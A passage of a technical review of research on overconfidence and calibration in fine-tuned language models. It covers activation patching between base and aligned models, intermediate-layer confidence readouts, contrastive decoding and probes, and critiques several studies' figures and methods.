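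It is also unclear how the direction was found, because the main text gives the formula above but an appendix describes linear probes aligned with calibration error. The method failed to improve calibration consistently in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, although all three show the same late fall in ECE. So the late fall doesn't seem to depend on one direction that this method can find in every model.

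### Components behind stated confidence

Other researchers have intervened on confidence stated in words, which may depend on different components from those that set the probability of an answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters, which answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They selected the cases where this sharply lowered the model's preference for high ratings, then traced the attention heads and feed-forward layers responsible.

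In Qwen2.5 3B, these components were mostly feed-forward layers between layer 24 and layer 35, the last one. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, the strongest component was an attention head in layer 14. However, the method may not isolate the model's response to errors. Replacing a wrong answer with the correct one also replaces an answer the model generated with one it didn't, and the components may respond to that difference.

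Zhao and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the top ten components with their averages over the prompts containing correct answers. On PopQA, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.492 to 0.295 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 in Llama.

Llama's ECE is almost perfect, but its Brier score is 0.161, about what a model would score if it was right 20% of the time and stated 20% for every answer. If Llama's accuracy was near 20%, which is plausible for such a small model on obscure facts, the intervention may have removed nearly all the difference between its ratings of right and wrong answers. A milder intervention, which shifted the components' outputs instead of overwriting them, produced a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146).

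The components' effects are also not additive. Ablating Qwen's top ten components one at a time lowered the score for high ratings by a total of about 20.3, but ablating them together lowered it by only 8.5. The components overlap in what they do, so ablating them separately can't measure each one's share of the overconfidence. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) proposes a related method, suppressing attention heads that promote overconfident errors or fail to support correct answers.

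The layer that seems to matter also depends on the position in the text. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) moved activations between prompts in Gemma 3 27B. The effect on stated confidence peaked at layer 25 for a token just after the answer, but rose sharply only after layer 30 for the token from which the model states its confidence.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted confidence directions from base models and used them to raise or lower the stated confidence of the instruction-tuned versions. This worked in all three model families, so fine-tuning had not removed the models' ability to respond to these directions. The result doesn't show how much the tuned models normally rely on them.

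*DualStake* (2026) inserted the average hidden state from correctly answered questions into other runs of the same model. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, this generally shifted stated confidence more than inserting a randomly chosen state did, especially in the middle layers. The effect was weaker and less uniform in the base model. Instruction tuning may have strengthened the link between these states and stated confidence, or the base model may be worse at giving confidence ratings when asked.

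### When an intervention works on an unchanged component

An intervention that improves calibration can act on a component that fine-tuning never touched. Suppose a base model and its aligned version are both right 70% of the time on two-option questions. The base model's confidence is 0.70 and the aligned model's is 0.95, because fine-tuning changed layer 5. Both models have the same entropy neuron in the last layer. Raising its activation until it halves every margin has these effects:

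| Model | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Aligned | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The intervention removes more than half of the aligned model's calibration error, but the error came from layer 5. Someone who tested only the aligned model could easily attribute the error to the last layer. BaseCal's learned map could lead to the same mistake.

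To link a component to fine-tuning, researchers need to show that it behaves differently in the base and fine-tuned models and that restoring its base behaviour reduces the overconfidence. The late rise in the margin that Huang and colleagues observed doesn't meet either condition, since it appears in both base and aligned models.

### Patching a base model into its aligned version

The most direct test would be to patch activations from the base model into the aligned one. Researchers would give both models the same plain prompt, replace the aligned model's residual stream after layer $l$ with the base model's, run the remaining aligned layers, and record the answer and its confidence. Repeating this at every layer would show how ECE changes as the base model performs more of the computation. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this kind of patching, between two models on the same input,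 from the usual kind, which moves activations between two inputs in one model.

The patch after the last layer would test the unembedding, because any remaining overconfidence would have to come from the aligned model's unembedding or final normalisation.

Patching every token is equivalent to giving the aligned model the base model's first $l$ layers, because the later layers take no other input. Zhou's layer swaps were therefore a version of this test, although Zhou didn't measure calibration. If researchers patch only the last token, later attention layers can still use the aligned model's states at the question's earlier tokens. Comparing the two patches would show how much of the extra confidence comes through those earlier tokens.

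*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a measure that would suit this test:

$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{target}}}{m_{\text{donor}}-m_{\text{target}}}$$

The donor model supplies the activations, and the target model receives them. If $m$ is the logit margin, an aligned target with a confidence of 0.95 has a margin of 2.94, and a base donor with a confidence of 0.70 has a margin of 0.85. A patch that lowers the target's margin to 1.90 removes about half of the difference, so $R$ is about 0.5.

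The paper averages $R$ over patches in both directions. Reporting the directions separately would be better for confidence, because Zhou found that the effect of the late layers depends on which early layers come before them. $R$ also becomes unstable on questions where the two models have almost the same margin. It can't replace ECE, because it doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct.

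Patching several layers' outputs at once could make the effect look more localised than it is. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends patching single layers first, and using windows of layers only when the single-layer effects are small.

No published study seems to have run this test with calibration as the outcome. Du and colleagues came close when they patched hidden states between base and post-trained models that were judging statements true or false. Patches from the base model into the post-trained one almost always worked, while patches in the other direction often failed. This result is encouraging because it suggests that a post-trained model can use its base model's states.

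They measured the log-ratio of the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE", which is the logit margin between the two answers. But to compare where the two models store knowledge, they rescaled each model's results to run from 0 to 1. The rescaled results would have been identical if post-training had doubled every margin, so this comparison can't detect the change in scale that overconfidence could involve.

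In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) patched activations between Llama 3.2 1B and its Instruct version layer by layer, and measured how strongly the model favoured the human-preferred response in 80 pairs from Anthropic's data. Patching the tuned model's activations into the base model increased this preference in the middle layers but had little effect in the early and late ones. A regression on the distance between the two models' activations also singled out layer 8 of 16.

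If preference and confidence changed in the same places, that would be evidence against overconfidence arising in the late layers. But the experiment covers one small pair of models, and Chaudhury describes the tuned model as supervised in one place and as DPO in another. It is also hard to explain why the effect is large in the middle layers and small in the late ones. If a patch replaced the whole residual stream after the last layer, the base model should behave almost exactly like the tuned one, so the effect there should be close to the full difference between them. A small late effect would mean that the two models barely differ on these pairs, or that the patch replaced only part of the stream. In the first case, the large effect in the middle layers would probably be disruption caused by the patch.

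## Intermediate-layer readouts tested as confidence scores

Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of questions correctly, and one of its middle layers gives every answer a confidence of 0.40. The layer's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score. Now suppose the model's output gives every right answer a confidence of 0.9 and every wrong one 0.7. The output's ECE is 0.46 and its Brier score is worse than the layer's (0.298 against 0.240), but its AUROC is 1 because every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. Changing 0.9 to 1 and 0.7 to 0 would bring the output's ECE and Brier score to 0, while changing the layer's single score to another value would not improve any of the three measures.

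A low ECE at an intermediate layer can easily arise by accident. The probability that a lens assigns to the model's final answer is usually close to zero in the early layers. If it averages 0.9 at the output and accuracy is 0.4, the average must cross 0.4 at some point in between. Picking the layer with the lowest ECE out of 32 therefore tends to select one near that crossing, even if that layer holds no information about which answers are right.

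A convincing test therefore reports AUROC as well as ECE, and it uses separate sets of questions to choose the layer and to measure the result. It also needs a comparison with temperature scaling, which does not change the hidden states. Both methods fit one number to labelled questions, either the layer's index or the temperature that divides the output logits. If the chosen layer does no better than a fitted temperature, there is little reason to read confidence from an intermediate layer.

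### Late layers in many languages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested models from eight families, most of them post-trained, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from MMMLU, a human translation of MMLU that covers 15 languages including English, and Belebele, a reading test in 122 language varieties. At each layer, they applied the model's unembedding and recorded the probability of the model's final answer. Because they scored the same answer at every layer, accuracy does not change with depth. Joshi and colleagues instead let each layer of Phi-2 choose its own answer. Scoring the final answer is the better design for a confidence score, because it is the only answer users see.

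In English, LLaMA3 (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) became better calibrated with depth and had its lowest ECE at the output. In most other languages, ECE was lowest before the output, at layer 24 or later in LLaMA3 and layer 26 or later in Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual chat model that also has 32 layers. Reading LLaMA3 at layer 29 instead of the output lowered ECE by more than 0.13 in German and 0.16 in Hindi but slightly raised it in English. Zhou and colleagues report the same late dip in ECE for most non-English languages in all eight families and in Llama 3.1 70B.

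They turned this into three methods, each fitted on validation questions and tested on others. The first uses the single layer with the lowest average ECE across languages. The ensemble averages the distributions of all layers with a lower ECE than the output. The third method, Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble (LACE), builds a separate ensemble for each language, so it has to know the language of the question. These are the results on MMMLU:

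| Model and readout | ECE | ECE, scaled | Brier | Brier, scaled | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, output | 0.224 | 0.234 | 0.230 | 0.226 | 0.641 |
| LLaMA3, best layer | 0.143 | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.206 | 0.714 |
| LLaMA3, ensemble | 0.118 | 0.113 | 0.202 | 0.200 | 0.739 |
| LLaMA3, LACE | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.205 | 0.197 | 0.729 |
| Aya, output | 0.244 | 0.154 | 0.305 | 0.238 | 0.683 |
| Aya, best layer | 0.176 | 0.093 | 0.271 | 0.225 | 0.667 |
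| Aya, ensemble | 0.131 | 0.102 | 0.238 | 0.222 | 0.686 |
| Aya, LACE | 0.114 | 0.049 | 0.227 | 0.219 | 0.684 |

"Scaled" means after temperature scaling, and AUROC is the value before it. The intermediate layers have much lower ECE than the output, with or without scaling. But LACE gets a separate temperature for each language, while the output gets one temperature for all of them. This puts the output at a disadvantage in LLaMA3, whose average confidence is close to its accuracy in English (0.588 and 0.612) but far below it in Japanese (0.240 and 0.430). A fair comparison with LACE would also give the output a separate temperature for each language, but the paper doesn't report those results.

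The ECE values themselves are also doubtful. Aya's average confidence on MMMLU is 0.769 and its accuracy is 0.488, so its ECE should be at least the difference, 0.281, but the table gives 0.244. LLaMA3's ECE in Chinese is wrong in the other direction. Its accuracy there is 0.231, with an average confidence of 0.222 on right answers and 0.236 on wrong ones. These figures put a ceiling on ECE, the average distance between confidence and outcome:

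$$0.231\times(1-0.222)+0.769\times0.236\approx0.36$$

The reported value is 0.419. Averaging the bins without weighting them by size could produce both errors. The Brier scores and AUROCs don't depend on bins, so they are safer to compare.

### An overconfident model and an underconfident one

Of the two models, only Aya is overconfident on these questions, and its intermediate layers add little. Aya's output confidence ranks answers about as well as any other readout, so most of the gain must come from correcting the scale of the confidence. Scaling the output with one fitted temperature lowers its Brier score from 0.305 to 0.238, about four-fifths of the way to the best scaled result in the table. Zhou and colleagues also tried isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with a fitted value and only requires that higher confidences never get lower values. This gives Brier scores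 of 0.220 for the output and 0.215 for LACE.

On Belebele, Aya's output ranks answers better than the intermediate readouts do, with an AUROC of 0.729 compared with 0.668 to 0.702. After temperature scaling, the output also has a lower Brier score (0.172) than the best single layer (0.192) or the ensemble (0.176). LACE lowers the score to 0.164, but so does isotonic regression on the output alone.

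LLaMA3's gains include better ranking of correct answers above wrong ones, which rescaling the output's confidence couldn't produce. On MMMLU, its AUROC rises from 0.641 at the output to 0.739 with the ensemble. In Llama 3.1 70B, AUROC rises from 0.652 to 0.846 with the best single layer. Layers chosen on one test also help somewhat on another. Layers picked for each language on Belebele raised LLaMA3's AUROC on MMMLU from 0.661 to 0.706, but Aya's only from 0.689 to 0.693.

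But LLaMA3, the model in which earlier layers rank answers better, is *under*confident in these tests, whereas fine-tuning usually causes overconfidence. Outside English, its average confidence is 0.345 and its accuracy is 0.412.

LLaMA3's low confidence may also reflect the answer format more than uncertainty about the answer. Zhou and colleagues describe the four options' probabilities as summing to one, which would make the largest at least 0.25. But LLaMA3's average confidence is 0.240 in Japanese and 0.232 in Chinese, so the probabilities must come from the whole vocabulary. If the four letters get only half of the total probability because the model may start its answer with something else, its confidence will look low even when one letter is much more probable than the other three.

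The Chinese results also suggest a problem with the prompt or the format. LLaMA3 scores below chance on MMMLU in Chinese, but it answers 77% to 81% of the Chinese questions in Belebele correctly. Belebele is easier because the passage contains the answer, but a model that reads Chinese this well should not score below chance on MMMLU. A simple check would be to rescale the output probabilities of the four answer letters so that they sum to one. If the output's AUROC then rose to about 0.74, the advantage of the earlier layers would come from the format.

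### A missing normalisation

Zhou and colleagues' published formula for the intermediate layers multiplies the hidden state directly by the unembedding matrix, without the final normalisation. If their code does the same, the output layer may look different from earlier layers simply because only its hidden state was normalised. A fitted temperature would remove only part of this difference, because the norm of the residual stream varies between questions.

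The layers selected for Llama 3.1 70B suggest that this may have happened. The model has 80 layers, and the paper's lists for German, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian all include layer 80, although the method admits only layers with a lower ECE than the final one. This could be a numbering error. Otherwise, a readout of the last layer without normalisation was better calibrated than the model's real output, and the difference would come entirely from the normalisation, since the two readouts use the same hidden state.

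### Where confidence crosses accuracy

LLaMA3 isn't underconfident on every task. When it writes out solutions to MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, its token probabilities are far too high. Zhou and colleagues measured confidence there in two ways, one of them the gap between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the whole solution. They then found the layer with the lowest ECE for each language, using the same 100 problems to choose the layer and to measure its ECE:

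| Language | Accuracy | ECE at the output | Lowest ECE | Layer with lowest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64% | 0.180 | 0.119 | 29 |
| German | 55% | 0.262 | 0.099 | 29 |
| Spanish | 55% | 0.267 | 0.060 | 29 |
| Russian | 53% | 0.303 | 0.082 | 30 |
| Japanese | 45% | 0.369 | 0.062 | 28 |
| French | 41% | 0.425 | 0.051 | 27 |
| Thai | 41% | 0.427 | 0.090 | 27 |
| Bengali | 18% | 0.660 | 0.016 | 23 |

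The largest improvement is in Bengali, where the model solves only 18% of the problems. This looks like the constant-confidence trap, since ECE at layer 23 would be tiny if the average gap there were close to 0.18 for every solution. The best layer is also deeper in languages where accuracy is higher. It is 29 or 30 where LLaMA3 solves more than half of the problems, 27 or 28 where it solves 41% to 45%, and 23 in Bengali. We'd expect this if confidence rises with depth in much the same way in every language and the best layer is where confidence passes the model's accuracy. The paper doesn't report AUROC for this comparison, but the researchers released the values for each layer with their code.

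Zhou and colleagues also ran a version with separate questions for choosing and testing, averaged over 20 random splits. The first two columns are for MGSM and the last two for MKQA, a set of open-ended questions:

| Readout | MGSM, English | MGSM, other languages | MKQA, English | MKQA, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.148 | 0.384 | 0.155 | 0.257 |
| One layer for all languages | 0.176 | 0.251 | 0.250 | 0.240 |
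| Layer chosen for each question | 0.201 | 0.192 | 0.220 | 0.237 |
| LACE | 0.181 | 0.193 | 0.182 | 0.211 |

Every method worsens the results for English. The gains in other languages are large on MGSM but small on MKQA, where using a single layer lowers the average over all languages only from 0.244 to 0.242. To choose a layer for each question, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the confidence at all depths. It did about as well as LACE on MGSM without having the language as an input.

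These ECEs are noisy because there are so few questions. If each test used half of the 100 questions per language, a bin would hold five questions on average. Even a perfectly calibrated score would then have an ECE of around 0.14 if its confidences were evenly spread. A small validation set also makes the choice of layers unstable. On MMMLU, the layers selected with 100 examples had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.51 with those selected with 1,000. More importantly, the comparison doesn't include temperature-scaled output. Since the model is overconfident here, a fitted temperature might do as well as any choice of layer.

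### Is English-centred alignment the cause?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that alignment, done mostly in English, re-specialises the final layer for English and makes confidence less reliable in other languages. They point out that earlier research places the representations shared between languages in the middle and late-intermediate layers, while alignment acts most directly on the output distribution. They also note that the models with the most English-centred alignment have the largest calibration gaps between English and other languages. LLaMA3's ECE, for example, is 0.185 higher in other languages than in English.

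This is an interpretation, because they didn't compare any base model with its aligned version. Some of their evidence fits an explanation based on pre-training at least as well. The gap in ECE is 0.055 in Qwen2.5, whose pre-training text covers 29 languages, but 0.016 in Qwen3, whose text covers 119. Across the languages of Belebele, LLaMA3's AUROC rises with the language's share of pages in Common Crawl (a rank correlation of 0.66), a large archive of web text, which is a source of pre-training text but not of preference data.

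Mukherjee and colleagues found that weight changes were spread evenly across layers, which also counts against a change mainly in the final layer. Running the same readouts on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B would test the alignment explanation directly. If ECE in languages other than English already rises over the base model's last few layers, alignment can't be the reason.

### Combining readouts from many layers

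Instead of choosing one layer, researchers can give a classifier the readouts of all of them and train it to predict whether the answer is right. *LLM Microscope* does this with six instruction-tuned models. From the logit lens or the tuned lens, it takes four features for each layer and token position:

- the entropy of the distribution
- the rank of the token that the model finally generated
- whether that token is among the most probable ones that together hold 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the probability
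- the negative logarithm of its probability

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learns from these features on 80% of about 6,600 TriviaQA questions and is tested on the rest. This table shows how often each method correctly predicts whether the model's answer is right:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
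| Always predict the more common outcome | 0.699 | 0.591 | 0.621 | 0.735 | 0.567 | 0.565 |
| Ask the model to rate its answer | 0.789 | 0.599 | 0.634 | 0.762 | 0.727 | 0.652 |
| Logit-lens features | 0.782 | 0.779 | 0.776 | 0.774 | 0.751 | 0.729 |
| Tuned-lens features | 0.779 | 0.775 | 0.775 | – | – | – |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.759 | 0.679 | 0.702 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.749 |

The lens features beat the model's own rating by a wide margin in both Llama 2 models, but not in Llama 3 8B. The choice of lens makes almost no difference. This isn't surprising, because a trained classifier can learn to correct for a lens that is consistently too flat or too sharp.

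The experiment shows that the readouts contain information about correctness, but not that the intermediate readouts add anything to the final layer's, because the features include those of the final layer and the baselines are ratings that the model states when asked. To isolate the earlier layers' contribution, researchers would have to train the same forest on the final layer's features alone and compare the results. The classifier's accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on which side of the cut-off each prediction falls.

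### Scores for near-certain answers

Intermediate layers would be most useful for answers that the output already presents as nearly certain. Huang and colleagues tested several scores on such answers, using 500 right and 500 wrong ones with a confidence of at least 0.95 from each of two aligned models. These are the AUROCs for telling them apart:

| Score | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the final distribution | 0.686 | 0.732 |
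| The answer's confidence | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Final logit margin | 0.609 | 0.697 |
| Rise in margin from layers 8–16 to layers 24–32 | 0.622 | 0.592 |
| Commitment depth | 0.608 | 0.499 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.535 | 0.516 |

The two best scores both come from the output, even though the selection of answers puts them at a disadvantage. All the answers have a confidence between 0.95 and 1, so the output's scores have little room to vary, while commitment depth and the rise in the margin are much less restricted. Even so, commitment depth is no better than chance in Qwen.

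But the test covers only two simple summaries of the intermediate layers, and both depend on the logit lens. Huang and colleagues didn't try the probability of the final answer at each layer, which Zhou and colleagues used, or a combination of features from many layers.

Even the better scores have limited practical use. Huang and colleagues tested them on answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, of which 74.6% were right in Mistral and 73.8% in Qwen. Discarding the fifth with the highest entropy raised accuracy to 77.7% and 79.3%. Discarding the fifth with the lowest confidence gave the same figures, so entropy's small advantage disappeared. If every discarded answer had been wrong, accuracy would have risen to about 93% and 92%.

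### Contrasting late and earlier layers

Layer-contrastive decoding, known from a method called DoLa, uses the earlier layers to change the answer instead of scoring it. It subtracts a fraction of an earlier layer's logits from the final ones before the model picks a token:

$$\tilde z = z^{(L)}-\alpha z^{(l)}$$

Huang and colleagues tested 24 settings on 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers, and accepted only settings that kept at least 97% of the right answers. The best accepted settings they list corrected four errors and lost no right answers. In Mistral, subtracting layer 20 corrected 22 errors but made 16 right answers wrong. In Qwen, one setting made 99% of the right answers wrong.

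A larger test on four aligned models gave similar results. In Llama 3.1 8B, the contrast removed 3.4% of the confident errors, but an ordinary run without it removed 3.2% by the same count. In Mistral, the figures were 6.2% with the contrast and 3.7% without it.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the intermediate layers hold no concentrated knowledge of obscure facts that a contrast could bring out. That may be true, but the method is a poor test of whether late layers override a better answer from earlier ones. Suppose a wrong answer leads the right one by 4 logits at the output but trails it by 1 at an earlier layer. The contrast subtracts the earlier layer's logits, scaled by $\alpha$, which penalises the answer that scored higher there. With an $\alpha$ of 0.2, the wrong answer's lead therefore grows to 4.2. To make use of the earlier layer's better answer, we would have to add its logits.

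Among confident errors on TriviaQA, the first token of the correct answer was one of the five most probable tokens at the output in 46% of cases for Mistral and 56% for Qwen. On PopQA, the figures were only 21% and 28%. A different readout might therefore recover some well-known facts, but probably fewer of PopQA's more obscure ones.

### Probes before and after preference tuning

A trained probe can find information that none of these simple scores uses. Huang and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to Mistral's hidden states at four depths, using 2,000 confident right answers and 2,000 confident errors. They tested each probe on questions that it hadn't seen in training. These are the AUROCs before and after ordinary and bounded direct preference optimisation (DPO):

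| Model | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mistral-7B Base" | 0.739 | 0.753 | 0.781 | 0.809 |
| After ten epochs of DPO | 0.735 | 0.774 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| After ten epochs of bounded DPO | 0.728 | 0.779 | 0.807 | 0.823 |

Ten epochs of DPO barely changed what the probes could detect, although the number of confident errors rose by about a third. In a separate comparison, apparently after one epoch, DPO lowered the AUROC of two output scores, from 0.686 to 0.615 for final entropy and from 0.612 to 0.564 for the answer's confidence. These results suggest that preference tuning can make the output probabilities less informative about correctness without removing that information from the hidden states.

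The first row probably doesn't describe a base model. The true base Mistral made only 97 confident errors, far too few for this experiment, and elsewhere the paper uses "base" for the Instruct model from which DPO started. If the first row is that Instruct model, the comparison shows the effect of extra preference tuning on an already aligned model. But even the Instruct model made only 1,615 confident errors, so it is unclear where all 2,000 came from.

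Some of the probes' success may also come from recognising the type of question. In the paper's breakdown, PopQA questions account for 72% of the aligned Mistral's confident errors but only 50% of its confident right answers. A probe that only detected whether a question came from PopQA would therefore reach an AUROC of 0.61. Testing the probes within each dataset would remove this advantage.

The results also give no reason to prefer a middle layer, since AUROC rises with depth in all three models and is highest at layer 31 of 32. Information that isn't reflected in the output is still linearly readable at that layer, so the loss may occur when the model turns a hidden state of 4,096 numbers into a single probability. Huang and colleagues didn't fit a probe to the final hidden state. If such a probe also scored about 0.81, a confidence score could use the last layer alone.
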